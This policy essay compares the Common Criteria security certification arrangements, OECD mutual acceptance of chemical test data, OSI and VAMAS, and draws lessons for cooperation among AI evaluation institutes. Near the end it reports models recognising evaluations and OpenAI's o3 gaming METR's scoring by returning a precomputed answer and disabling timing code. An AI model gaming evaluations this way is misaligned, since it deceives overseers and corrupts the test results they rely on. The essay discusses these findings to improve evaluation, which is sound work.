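Members were supposed to assess one another's certification bodies at least every five years, and a new body had to let existing members observe one of its evaluations. These checks mostly cover procedure, whereas national physics laboratories measure the same object and compare their results. Two security laboratories could both follow the rules yet differ in how they would judge the same product, and nobody would find out unless both happened to evaluate it.

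Recognizing other countries' evaluations saved work. atsec, a company that evaluates products, reports in *One Year of EUCC* that it completed more than 238 evaluations under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes. The American scheme listed 52 of the evaluated products, which would otherwise have needed a second evaluation to be listed.

### Why recognition shrank in 2014

The arrangement's management committee agreed on a new approach in Paris in September 2012. Government agencies, companies and laboratories would jointly write "collaborative" protection profiles, which several countries could then use when buying products. Members would recognise certificates based on these profiles, but other certificates only up to EAL2. According to CCRA (2012), every country supported the joint profiles, which they expected to make results more repeatable and comparable. Two countries objected to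 the EAL2 limit. The German cybersecurity agency BSI explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that the new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014 and that members kept recognising older certificates.

Evaluators working above EAL2 spend more time on design documents and on searching for weaknesses, so their verdicts depend more on judgement. Lipner writes that some members began to question the process as early as 2005, and that the members eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit. They preferred narrow lists of functions with specified tests. In 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

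atsec (2013) had a different explanation. Its blog post argued that the arrangement was "bound to fail" because it did not specify how competent schemes and laboratories had to be, or supervise them well enough to make their results comparable. If so, the members could have improved supervision and kept the higher limit. As an evaluation company, atsec had an interest in keeping detailed evaluations. But it was right that the replacement was slow to arrive: almost a year after the Paris meeting, none of the 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website was a collaborative one.

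European governments continued to recognise each other's certificates at higher assurance levels, typically up to EAL4, and beyond that for certain kinds of hardware such as smartcards (CyberCercle, 2026). A certificate's value therefore came to depend on where a company used it.

| Certificate, without a collaborative profile | Recognised under the CCRA, 2000–2014 | Recognised under the CCRA since 2014 | Recognised under the European agreement |
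|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall at EAL4 | Up to EAL4 | Up to EAL2 | Up to EAL4 |
| Smartcard chip at EAL6 | Up to EAL4 | Up to EAL2 | Up to EAL6 |

### The European Union's own scheme

The EU later replaced its members' national schemes with a single one, EUCC, which has applied since 27 February 2025. National schemes had one more year to finish evaluations in progress. EUCC laboratories still use the Common Criteria, but certificates have two main levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on how thoroughly the laboratory looked for weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

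EUCC's relation to the worldwide arrangement is unsettled. A country outside the EU that wants its EUCC certificates recognised in the EU must sign an agreement with the Union. For certificates at the high assurance level, the agreement must also provide for the two sides to assess each other's certification bodies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) states that these agreements should replace existing ones. Member states may continue their current arrangements "for a limited period", but the regulation gives no end date.

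The smartcard and digital security industry dislikes this uncertainty. Eurosmart's *EU Common Criteria (EUCC) Certification Scheme* urged member states to uphold the CCRA until the EU has an equivalent agreement with other countries. The outcome also matters outside Europe, because EU countries issue over 60% of the roughly 350 Common Criteria certificates awarded each year (EU cybersecurity agency figures, cited in Digital Watch's *European Commission launches EU cybersecurity certification scheme for ICT products*). For now the two systems coexist, and the CCRA is still gaining members. Cyprus joined in August 2025 and accepts certificates but does not issue them (Common Criteria's *News and Events*).

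### Cost, paperwork and old versions

Companies complained about paperwork long before the merger. By the mid-1980s, American evaluators were asking for design documents even for C2 and B1 products. Companies hired people to write documents that satisfied evaluators but did not help the engineers. Early Common Criteria evaluations were much the same, according to Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's secure development programme. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better under attack than others, though Lipner gives no failure rates for the two groups.

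Certificates also go out of date. If a company releases a new version every three months and an evaluation takes a year, the certified version will be four releases old when the certificate arrives. Vulnerabilities also come to light after certification. Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University discussed this in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. Bakhtina's team matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products other than smartcards and found that about six in ten became public after the certification date. Some of these vulnerabilities may be in parts that the laboratory did not evaluate, so the figure is not an error rate for laboratories.

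*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) classifies a fix for an exploitable vulnerability in a certified product as a major change, which should require re-evaluation. In the meantime, a buyer may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

These criticisms have reasonable replies. Bakhtina argues that buyers expect too much of a Common Criteria certificate, which confirms only that a laboratory checked certain claims about a defined version of a product in a defined configuration. Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, but accepts that it made companies take security more seriously. Most major companies sought C2 ratings, and the functions C2 required are now common, though companies might have added them anyway.

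### Would an earlier merger have avoided these faults?

An earlier merger probably would not have prevented most of these problems. The American centre was working alone when it asked for too many documents and left network software out of its evaluations, and a merger in 1985 would have spread these practices sooner. The actual merger also gave the governments a chance to drop the Orange Book's combined ratings, whose drawbacks had become clear only through use.

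Sharing a scheme made some problems worse. Changes to the 2000 arrangement needed every member's consent, and nine years passed between the first doubts that Lipner mentions and the new limit. Recognition also let a company choose among laboratories in several countries, which gave it a reason to pick a lenient one. Both problems would affect a shared scheme no matter when its members set it up.

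American officials also foresaw the limits of recognition before the merger. Staff at the NSA and its evaluation centre told the National Research Council's committee that accepting foreign ratings might be feasible up to about B1, but not higher. B1 corresponds roughly in assurance to EAL4, the limit the governments set in 2000. The officials' reluctance seems to have come from the amount of judgement in high-level evaluations and the need to protect classified data, neither of which an earlier agreement would have changed.

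The European countries are the best evidence on the other side, because they merged their criteria early and later recognised one another's certificates at higher levels. But they had other advantages, including detailed joint documents for smartcards on how to rate attacks and what a laboratory must be able to do, which EUCC has taken over. Chemical regulators have accepted one another's test data since the 1980s, so recognition doesn't have to shrink as a scheme gets older.

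AI evaluation bodies could copy the way the Common Criteria separates functions from assurance. A report might state which ability the testers looked for and, separately, how hard they tried to find it, including their time, tools and number of attempts. Two bodies could then recognise each other's results for low-effort tests while still running their own intensive ones. Expert attacks on a model involve more judgement and more secrets, so governments may keep repeating those tests themselves even after agreeing on everything else.

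## OECD chemical tests: agreement reached as national laws came in

Regulators often want to know how a new pesticide or industrial chemical affects people and wildlife before a company sells it. Laboratories test it on rats, fish, algae and, increasingly, cells in dishes. In the 1970s many governments passed laws on these tests, and companies that sold abroad faced repeating the same experiments for each country. In 1981 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept one another's test data. The laws were still new, so the agreement is a strong candidate for an example of alignment during the scoping phase.

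### New laws for the same chemicals

Japan passed a chemicals law in 1973, and the United States passed its Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. The European Community followed in September 1979 with a directive called the Sixth Amendment. By 1982, ten of the OECD's 24 members had such laws and at least three more had drafts, according to *OECD Efforts to Harmonize New Chemicals Testing* (von Marschall, 1982). OECD countries made about 80% of the world's chemicals, so separate rules could affect a lot of trade.

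The American law required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical and to hand over any safety data they already had, but they didn't have to run tests unless the EPA ordered them. The European law required companies to submit the results of a fixed set of tests at least 45 days before selling a new chemical.

### From expert groups to a binding decision

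The OECD had worked on individual substances such as mercury since 1971. By the mid-1970s, thousands of new chemical products were entering the market each year, and members decided to develop common tools for testing them (OECD, *The Environment, Health and Safety Programme*, 2013). In the late 1970s, expert groups began work on two sets of documents.

The first set, the Test Guidelines, describes how to carry out each test. The second, the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), covers how a laboratory plans, records and stores its work. A study director signs a plan before the experiment begins. Staff who correct an entry must leave the old one readable, people outside the study check the work, and the laboratory keeps the raw data. Experts from 17 countries wrote these principles under American leadership, starting from rules that the FDA had published in 1976 (OECD). The Network's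 2026 guidance was also based on one member's text.

The OECD's Council, which can bind member countries, endorsed accepting foreign data in 1978 and adopted the full rule on 12 May 1981. Under OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), data from tests that follow both the Guidelines and GLP "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment". OECD's *Council acts on mutual acceptance of data* notes that accepting such data is mandatory, but that the Council only recommended that members use the Guidelines and GLP in their own testing.

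The members could agree to this because each kept control of its own decisions.

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| How should a laboratory run the test? | OECD members together |
| Did the laboratory work properly? | The laboratory's own government, under OECD rules |
| Which tests must a company submit? | Each country |
| Which results are too dangerous? | Each country |
| May the company sell the chemical? | Each country |

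Suppose a test finds that 8 milligrams of a chemical per litre of water kills half the fish within four days. One country restricts chemicals that do this at concentrations below 10 milligrams per litre, and another restricts only those that do it below 1. Both must accept the test result, but only the first will restrict the chemical.

### How settled was national practice?

The laws were in force in several countries, but official testing under them had barely begun. By August 1982 the EPA had received about 1,650 notifications of new chemicals. It had formally ordered tests for nine and obtained tests for about 80 more through informal talks. It had not yet issued any rules requiring tests of chemicals already on the market. In Europe, the Sixth Amendment required companies to follow uniform methods and GLP, so member states could build these into their new laws from the start.

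Laboratories had more experience with the tests than governments did. Some large chemical companies routinely ran many of the basic tests while developing a product, and OECD members had provisionally applied the Guidelines and GLP before 1981. Some national laws had reached the fourth of the five stages of a method while the official testing programmes were only starting. The OECD agreed on methods slightly after scoping, but before governments had many results of their own.

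### The agreement that failed

Members also tried to agree on which tests to require. A draft decision of March 1981 would have required every country to assess all new chemicals with a minimum set of data, including short-term toxicity, skin and eye irritation, damage to genes, and effects on fish, water fleas and algae. Under the draft, a company could omit a test only for scientific reasons.

The Europeans would have had to add a few tests to their list, while the Americans would probably have had to rewrite their law, which barred the EPA from requiring tests of a group of chemicals just because they were new. The United States had started the push for harmonisation, and EPA officials under President Carter had thought they could introduce basic testing without a new law. The Reagan administration concluded that they couldn't, and it didn't want to amend the act.

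Cost was part of the argument. The OECD estimated that the minimum set would cost $32,000 to $61,000 per chemical, but half the chemicals on the American market in 1980 had annual sales of $50,000 or less.

In the Council's 1982 decision, members agreed only that "sufficient information" should be available before a new chemical goes on sale. The Council merely recommended the minimum set, from which countries could omit tests if they could justify it, and said that the set "can serve as a basis" for a first assessment (OECD). Some members had wanted "shall serve". Writing shortly before the vote, von Marschall expected wording broad enough for every country to keep its law unchanged, and thought such vagueness would defeat the purpose.

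Within about two years, the same countries succeeded with one agreement and largely failed with another. The successful one let them keep their laws, while the other required the United States to change a law it had passed only six years earlier. This supports the claim that the chance to align methods can end early, at least for whatever a statute has fixed. But the United States had also changed presidents, and a willing administration could have asked Congress to amend the law.

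Data requirements have also become more similar since then, without a binding agreement. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* reports that South Korea in 2015 and Turkey in 2017 introduced laws similar to REACH, the EU's later chemicals law. Companies can reuse many of the test results they prepared for Europe.

### Inspectors and new members

The 1981 decision did not set up a system for checking whether a foreign laboratory had followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). In 1989 the Council told members to inspect laboratories and audit studies. It also limited the duty to accept data to data from countries with an authority that monitors GLP, as the Government of Canada explains. The national inspectorates review one another's procedures, which gives each government some reason to trust inspections it did not carry out.

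Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system since 1997. A country first joins provisionally and sets up an inspection programme, and the OECD then sends a team to evaluate the programme. If it passes, all other participants must accept the country's data (OECD). The system now covers 38 OECD members and seven other countries, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*.

These later arrivals are evidence against the scoping argument, since they adopted common methods long after the founders had written them, although they may have had less established practice to give up. CropLife International, which represents pesticide companies, told the OECD that one country dropped its plans for its own toxicology guidelines when it realised it had to use the OECD's.

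### Nine years to revise an algae test

One country usually proposes a guideline and leads the drafting. Experts comment, several laboratories may try the method on the same samples, and national coordinators must reach consensus. Until 2018, two committees and the Council then had to approve the text. The Council now lets its chemicals committee change the guidelines.

The OECD has more than 160 guidelines and has amended the collection almost every year, but a single change can take years. The OECD's *Draft Decision of the Council Supplementing the Decision of the Council* (2006) gives the history of several changes. Experts identified the need for a test on duckweed, a floating water plant, in 1995, and the text reached the Council in 2006. Two tests of how chemicals break down took under six years, partly because Britain had based its proposals on existing international standards.

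Revising an algae test took nine years, largely because experts disagreed about what to measure. Norway, which led the work, wanted to use only the average growth rate. Others wanted to use the final amount of algae as well. If untreated algae double six times during the test and treated algae double four times, the chemical has cut the growth rate by a third but the final amount by three quarters, from 64 times the starting amount to 16. A regulator who acts on reductions of 50% or more would act on the final amount but not on the growth rate.

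Even an established guideline can contain mistakes. In the up-and-down test for poisons, a laboratory doses one animal at a time, raising the dose for the next animal if the last one survives and lowering it if it dies. In January 2003 OECD staff found logic errors in the EPA software that accompanied the test. As with the GSM8K parser, the fault was in the software for applying the agreed method.

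The OECD withdraws test guidelines less often than it adds them. The Council's list of amendments shows nine deleted between 1981 and 2019, seven of them in 2012. The first guideline deleted, in 2001, was the traditional test for the dose that kills half a group of animals. By then, laboratories had three alternatives that used fewer animals, including the up-and-down test.

### Where the €309 million comes from

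The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemical safety programme saves governments and companies about €309 million a year, mostly because companies don't have to repeat tests.

| Item | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests not repeated | 206.9 |
| Tests of biocides, such as disinfectants, not repeated | 61.3 |
| Tests of new industrial chemicals avoided | 44.7 |
| Common formats for pesticide applications and reviews | 4.2 |
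| Tests of existing industrial chemicals avoided | 0.8 |
| Cost of running the programme | −8.4 |
| **Net saving** | **309.5** |

The pesticide figure shows how the method works. About 11 new pesticides appear each year, and testing one costs about €21.5 million, or €236.5 million for all 11. The OECD assumed that companies sell each pesticide in 3.5 regions of the world, and that without the agreement, regulators in each additional region after the first would reject 35% of the data. Repeating the rejected tests would cost €236.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35, or about €207 million.

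The 35% comes from asking companies what would happen without the agreement, and nobody can observe that. The OECD considers the figure conservative. If the true share were 20%, the pesticide saving would be €118 million. Governments might also have aligned their methods without the OECD, in which case less of the saving would be due to the programme.

The estimate leaves out medicines because drug companies gave inconsistent answers to the survey. It also leaves out some costs, counting only OECD staff and the travel and time of national delegates, not laboratories' spending on GLP or governments' spending on inspectors. The OECD also calculated that the programme spares about 32,700 animals a year from tests of new industrial chemicals, but some of these are spared by computer predictions and comparisons with similar chemicals, which replace tests altogether.

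Companies get nearly all of the savings. Governments save only about €2.2 million a year, by sharing pesticide reviews. This helps explain why the agreement has lasted, since companies have a strong reason to defend it.

### Animal tests and outside studies

The most common complaint is that the guidelines keep old animal tests in use. In 2024, 31 of the 76 guidelines on human health used cells, tissues or chemical reactions in place of live animals, according to a table in *History of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test guidelines*. Nine of the 10 guidelines on eye irritation used these methods, but only 1 of the 29 in the category for effects outside the main listed types did.

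Recent updates have been modest. In 2025 the OECD changed seven animal tests so that laboratories could collect tissue for "omics", which measures thousands of genes or other molecules at once. ICAPO (2025), a coalition of animal-protection groups, doubted that this would reduce the number of animals used. The OECD also published two guidelines for nanomaterials on 2 July 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials*). It had begun work on nanomaterial safety in 2006.

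Some unnecessary testing comes from national laws rather than the guidelines. A 2026 paper, publicised in Humane World for Animals' *Animals still being tested for nothing in the EU, new findings show*, found that some animal tests required by EU law may produce no useful information. If one country requires tests A and B and another requires B and C, a company that sells in both must run all three, and the 1981 decision only spares it from running B twice.

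Countries can drop a requirement without waiting for the OECD. In August 2026 the EPA issued guidance on replacing some animal tests of pesticide products with a calculation (Akhtar, 2026, *New US EPA documents released on use of the GHS Mixtures Equation*). For example, if an ingredient's lethal dose is 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and it makes up 20% of an otherwise harmless product, the product's estimated lethal dose is 500 / 0.2, or 2,500 milligrams per kilogram. In September the FDA (2026) changed its rules to make clear that drug companies can use non-animal methods where appropriate. But a company that also sells in a country that still requires the animal test has to run it.

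Scientists also dispute how much weight regulators should give to studies that don't follow GLP. In 2009 John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and colleagues complained that American and European regulators had preferred two industry-funded GLP studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, to hundreds of academic studies. GLP lets inspectors check what a laboratory did, but it doesn't show that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect harm. The 1981 decision doesn't stop governments from using other studies. Britain's medicines regulator may consider some studies from outside the OECD framework when it reviews clinical trials, though it still generally expects OECD data, according to EconoTimes' *MHRA May Review Non-OECD Non-Clinical Data in Individual Trial Applications* (2026).

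### Accepting another country's AI test data

AI evaluation bodies could copy the OECD's division of work. If Japan's institute ran an agreed protocol and kept full logs, Canada's institute could accept the results and apply its own threshold.

The saving would depend on the kind of test. Repeating an automated benchmark costs little compared with the €21.5 million for testing a pesticide, so institutes might as well run it again as a check. They would save more by sharing uplift studies, which need many human participants, although the results would go out of date much sooner than those of chemical tests.

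A nine-year revision would be far too slow for AI protocols, but record-keeping rules need revising less often. Members have amended the Test Guidelines almost every year but have revised the GLP principles only once, in 1997. This is another reason for AI institutes to agree on record-keeping rules before they agree on the content of their tests.

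## OSI and VAMAS: early standards and early comparisons

Chemical laboratories had years of experience with many of the tests that the OECD adopted in 1981. The engineers who planned Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) had much less to go on. From 1978 they worked on a complete set of international standards that would let any computer exchange data with any other, although networks were young and their designers disagreed about how they should work. Governments backed OSI, but by the mid-1990s the internet's protocols had become the world standard instead. (In networking, a protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data.)

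OSI is a common warning against standardising too early. In the Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS), by contrast, laboratories first compare their ways of measuring a new material, and standards bodies then use the results.

### Seven layers and many committees

In the 1970s and 1980s, computers from different makers often could not communicate. General Motors, for example, had dozens of factories and hundreds of suppliers with largely incompatible equipment. In 1977 British industry representatives, with French and American support, asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write standards for open networks. They also wanted to make room for competition with IBM and the telephone monopolies, as the historian Andrew Russell explained in *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013).

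The committee's chairman, Charles Bachman, began with a model that divided communication into seven layers. The internet protocols do the same work with fewer layers.

| OSI layer | Task | Rough internet counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Application | Services such as e-mail and file transfer | Application protocols |
| 6. Presentation | Putting data in a format both computers can read | Application protocols |
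| 5. Session | Starting, managing and ending a dialogue | Application protocols |
| 4. Transport | Getting data from one computer to the other | Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) |
| 3. Network | Finding a route across several networks | Internet Protocol (IP) |
| 2. Data link | Moving data between directly connected machines | Any local network |
| 1. Physical | Carrying signals over a cable or by radio | Any local network |

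A message starts at the top layer of the sender's computer and passes down. Each layer can add information that the same layer on the receiving computer uses and then removes. Engineers can therefore replace copper cable with optical fibre without rewriting the e-mail software.

The layers also let committees divide the work. The model defined each layer's task, and separate groups then wrote protocols for it. Every document went through four stages, from working draft to international standard, and any interested party could take part. Delegates even argued over whether a text should read "you will comply" or "you should comply". ISO published the model itself as a standard in 1984.

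The most serious dispute was about how data should travel. Telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, in which the network sets up a connection before sending anything, as it does for a phone call. Many computer scientists preferred datagrams, which are packets that travel separately. The committees put both into OSI, so two products could follow the standards and still be unable to exchange data because their makers had chosen different options.

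Governments tried to solve this by writing profiles, which listed the options that buyers should require. The American profile was the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered that, starting in August 1990, federal agencies buy computers that complied with OSI. The government withdrew the requirement in 1995 and let agencies choose the internet protocols instead.

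### Protocols that people could already use

The internet protocols were older than OSI. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published their basic design in 1974, drawing on the datagrams of a French engineer, Louis Pouzin. In 1975 Cerf and Pouzin submitted a protocol to the international telephone committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf then joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and developed TCP/IP with a small group of its contractors.

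ARPA helped pay for versions of TCP/IP in popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, so contractors had to switch or lose their connection. This mandate was harsher than GOSIP, but the contractors had working software to switch to. In 1991 Pouzin wrote that governments and companies always recommended OSI, yet TCP-based products were an easier and quicker way to connect different systems.

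Engineers revised the protocols as problems appeared. In October 1986 the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers were resending packets when the network was congested, which made the congestion worse. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Van Jacobson described a remedy in which a computer that loses packets sends much less, then gradually sends more. Sites could install this change one at a time because it didn't alter the packet format.

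By 1992 the internet community also wanted at least two independent implementations to work together before it advanced a proposed standard to the next level. If two teams read a vague specification differently, they would find out when their software failed to work together.

This way of working had drawbacks. In *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, a July 1992 talk to internet engineers, David Clark of MIT described it as "rough consensus and running code", but he also listed setting long-term direction among the things the engineers were bad at (Clark 1992). In his slides, he called security a critical problem and outlined the current plan for it, which was to leave security to the computers at each end and pray.

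### Was OSI too early or too slow?

Clark also made a well-known argument about timing, which is not in those slides but appears in Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks*. A new technology attracts a burst of research and later, once companies see its value, a burst of investment. A committee that writes its standard during the research may settle on a design that nobody understands well. If it waits until companies have spent billions on their own designs, they will ignore the standard. The committee should therefore write it between the two bursts, and if that gap is short there may be no good time. Tanenbaum thought OSI came too late, because universities were already using TCP/IP widely when the OSI protocols appeared.

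Other explanations don't depend on timing. Russell argues that OSI's openness was its fatal flaw, since anyone with a commercial interest could join and IBM's representatives were skilled at exploiting the resulting disputes. Price also mattered, because companies could implement TCP/IP for free but had to buy OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time.

Noel Chiappa, an internet engineer, thought Russell's history was accurate but too focused on committees. In *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to the article, Chiappa (2013) stressed that TCP/IP had a head start in users, which mattered because people get more from a network that already connects many others. According to Cisco's book review *The Elements of Networking Style*, the early OSI models also did not fit the protocols that computers used at the time.

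A dispute from 1992 shows that internet engineers could also choose too soon. They needed a replacement for IP, which was running short of addresses, and their leaders recommended looking to a protocol from OSI. Russell describes the revolt that followed as prejudice against anything from OSI. Dave Crocker, who helped manage the standards process at the time, rejects this account in another reply titled *OSI* (Crocker, 2013). He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders picked it before the community had finished comparing the candidates.

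OSI's committees fixed much of the design before they had experience with it, then took so long that users found an alternative. This is evidence against a comprehensive agreement among rivals that nobody can test until it is nearly complete. It is poor evidence that early agreement fails in general, since TCP/IP's designers also settled their main ideas early. But they were a small group, tried their ideas out on a working network and kept changing them.

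For AI, Clark's gap may not exist, since companies are investing heavily while research is still moving fast. But evaluation bodies only have to standardise their methods, not the models. They have still invested little enough in test software, records and staff that a good common method could replace what they have.

### Comparing first: how VAMAS works

G7 leaders agreed to set up VAMAS at their 1982 summit in Versailles, to promote trade in products made from new materials. It is the only one of the summit's 18 joint projects still running, according to *50th VAMAS Steering Committee Meeting* (西島, 2026). It has grown from eight members to 17, including the EU and ISO. China became a member in 2013 after about four years as an observer. The members turned down Russia. The American and British measurement institutes take turns running VAMAS (NIST, *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials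 and Standards*, 2022).

BMTA's *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS)* (2019) describes a typical project. Participants from several countries agree on the technical basis of a test method, then run an interlaboratory comparison and work out how consistent the results are. Standards bodies can use the method and its precision figures.

Those figures separate repeatability, the scatter when one laboratory repeats a measurement, from reproducibility, the scatter when different laboratories make it. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for repeated results within a laboratory and 5 for the averages of different laboratories. The standard deviation of a single result from a laboratory chosen at random is then √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4. A laboratory that considered only its own repeats would think its result was almost three times as precise as it is.

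One such project tested graphene, a sheet of carbon a single atom thick. Companies grow it by depositing carbon from a gas. They often check it with Raman spectroscopy, shining a laser at the sample and recording how the colour of the scattered light shifts. The resulting spectrum has two main peaks, called G and 2D. Researchers use the ratio of their heights and the width of the 2D peak to judge whether the sheet is a single layer.

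Turner, Paton and colleagues compared Raman measurements of graphene by 17 participants from universities, companies and national institutes (*International interlaboratory comparison of Raman spectroscopic analysis of CVD-grown graphene*, 2022). All followed the same protocol, and many of their results were fairly consistent, but the reported peak ratios differed by up to 200%. Britain's National Physical Laboratory led the work. In its announcement, *Improving the accuracy of international standards for graphene* (2022), a director of the company that supplied the samples called the disparity "incredible".

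The ratios differed because some participants had not corrected for how well their instruments detect each colour. An instrument that registers 90% of the light at the G peak but only 60% at the 2D peak will measure a true ratio of 3 as 2. The choice of software also affected the results. Programs find a peak's width by fitting one of several standard curves to the data, and with one curve the widths varied 15 times as much between programs as with another. Turner and colleagues recommended calibrating the instruments and using a consistent method to fit the peaks.

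As with the GSM8K test, a shared protocol had left out details that affected the results. The comparison could reveal those details before a standard was written without them.

### How many standards, and how soon?

There seems to be no complete count of the standards that followed VAMAS projects. BMTA lists five ISO documents based on VAMAS work, published between 1994 and 2007, on subjects such as classifying ceramics and measuring how thin films conduct heat. The full number must be larger. Quinn's *VARMAS After Twelve* reports that the ceramics group, active since 1987, contributed to many national and international test methods. NIMS's *Research Activities* lists 45 working areas and more than 80 projects since VAMAS was founded, but the number of projects does not show how many standards followed, because a project can improve a standard without producing a new one.

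The graphene comparison was meant to support an ISO document on how to examine this kind of graphene. ISO had registered the project by October 2021. According to ISO, the document was still a draft on 27 February 2026, almost four years after the comparison came out.

At the VAMAS steering committee's September 2025 meeting, Australia's Victoria Coleman said that the work depended heavily on particular individuals, research funds were hard to secure, and researchers needed persuading of the value of standards. 西島 recognised the same problems in Japan. AI institutes that rely on volunteers for joint tests could face similar difficulties.

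VAMAS also had an easier task than OSI. A laboratory can adopt a better way of measuring graphene on its own, whereas a computer network is useless until others join it. VAMAS may therefore have succeeded partly because of its subject, and not only because it compared methods before setting standards.

### How quickly do AI tests age?

An AI test may be obsolete before institutes have finished comparing how they run it, whereas graphene will have the same properties when its standard appears. This risk of obsolescence is the strongest reason to wait before agreeing on test content. It also makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because the knowledge gained by waiting may not last.

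Within 18 months of its release, a frontier model could solve nearly all of Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks that the Network used in two joint exercises. When Cybench came out in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints. Anthropic reported 35.9% for a model released in February 2025 and 76.5% for one released that September, both with ten attempts per task. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company reported about 100% with 30 attempts. The rise from 17.5% to about 100% overstates the pace of progress because the number of attempts also rose, but the two 2025 scores are comparable, and the second, about seven months later, was more than double the first.

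Other tests became outdated at different rates. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best scores on three demanding benchmarks from 2023 rose by 18.8, 48.9 and 67.3 percentage points within a year.

A test can't distinguish between models that score near its maximum. On 40 tasks, models that solve 98% and 96% on average differ by less than one task, and chance alone produces larger gaps. A very high score also can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. The same test may still be useful for small or older models. One open-weight model in the Network's July 2025 exercise succeeded in only about 10% of its Cybench attempts.

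Negotiation takes up part of the short time that a test is informative. The Network took seven months to get from its San Diego meeting to its first guidance. If institutes took that long to agree on a test that is informative for 18 months, they would have 11 months of common results, and if they took as long as the graphene standard did, they would have none.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets to measure how well models could tell tests from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The ability to recognise a test doesn't prove that a model will behave better during it, but it makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

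Some models cheat on evaluations. In June 2025 the non-profit METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited faults in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case METR had asked it to make a program faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned that answer and disabled the code needed to time the program properly. On another set of tasks METR found such behaviour in only 8 of 1,087 attempts, probably in part because the model could not see how it would be scored.

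The problem persisted in 2026. That year's International AI Safety Report found that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, draws on the same report to explain why results often fail to predict performance in ordinary use. Its recommendations include more standardised tests, which it expects to lower companies' costs, and room to adapt them to different languages and uses.

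Mistakes in a popular test can also affect everyone who uses it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, appeared in January 2025, and developers soon began reporting scores on it. In July the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's own team later reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. Institutes that all used these questions would have shared the errors, and could have found them only by using a different test or checking the answers.

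A common test could also make test recognition and cheating worse. If every institute uses the same prompts and software, developers are more likely to train on them, even by accident, and a model that learns to recognise one institute's test will also recognise the others.

### What ages more slowly

The usual reply is that institutes can standardise procedures, reporting formats and terms while leaving the questions free to change. OSI gives this some support. Few people today use the protocols written to accompany the OSI model, but engineers still use its vocabulary, such as "layer 3" and "layer 7".

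Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a version of this argument for AI regulation as a whole. They propose that each AI system come with a standard, machine-readable file describing its bias, energy use and training data. Governments would keep their own laws and limits. The format would have separate parts with version numbers, so that people could revise one part at a time, which is meant to address the fear that standards freeze technology.

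They also want buyers to make the format compulsory, and point to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that American procurement rules helped to spread. GOSIP was also a procurement requirement, and it failed, but it required suppliers to change how their products worked. To provide a list of components, suppliers only have to describe what they sell. A common report on an AI test is more like the list, so it is a better candidate for a mandate than a common test would be.

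The reply is strongest for procedures the model never encounters. A model can't recognise or exploit the format of an institute's logs or the way the institute reports uncertainty. Prompts, tools and time limits are also procedures, but the model does encounter them, so they can become outdated almost as fast as the questions. When testers moved from chatbots to agents, for example, they had to decide how many steps to allow and whether to provide internet access. Scoring rules are somewhere in between, as METR's two sets of tasks suggest.

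The terms "log" and "attempt" should last, but the Network changed what it meant by "elicitation" within five months. A definition can also go out of date when the thing it describes changes, and institutes will often take longer to notice an outdated definition than a saturated test.

A format that ages slowly has its own danger, because people build more and more on top of it. IP gives each address 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. That was plenty for a research network but not enough for the whole world. The internet community defined a replacement, IPv6, in 1996, but in 2013 it still carried only about 1% of internet traffic. Every IP packet already began with a version number, which made room for a successor but gave nobody a reason to switch.

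Evaluation bodies that agree early on a format for logs and reports should therefore leave room for entries nobody has thought of yet, and decide who may change the format and when everyone has to move to a new version. For prompts, tools and questions, VAMAS is the better model, so the bodies would agree on a trial version that they expect to replace, and compare results.
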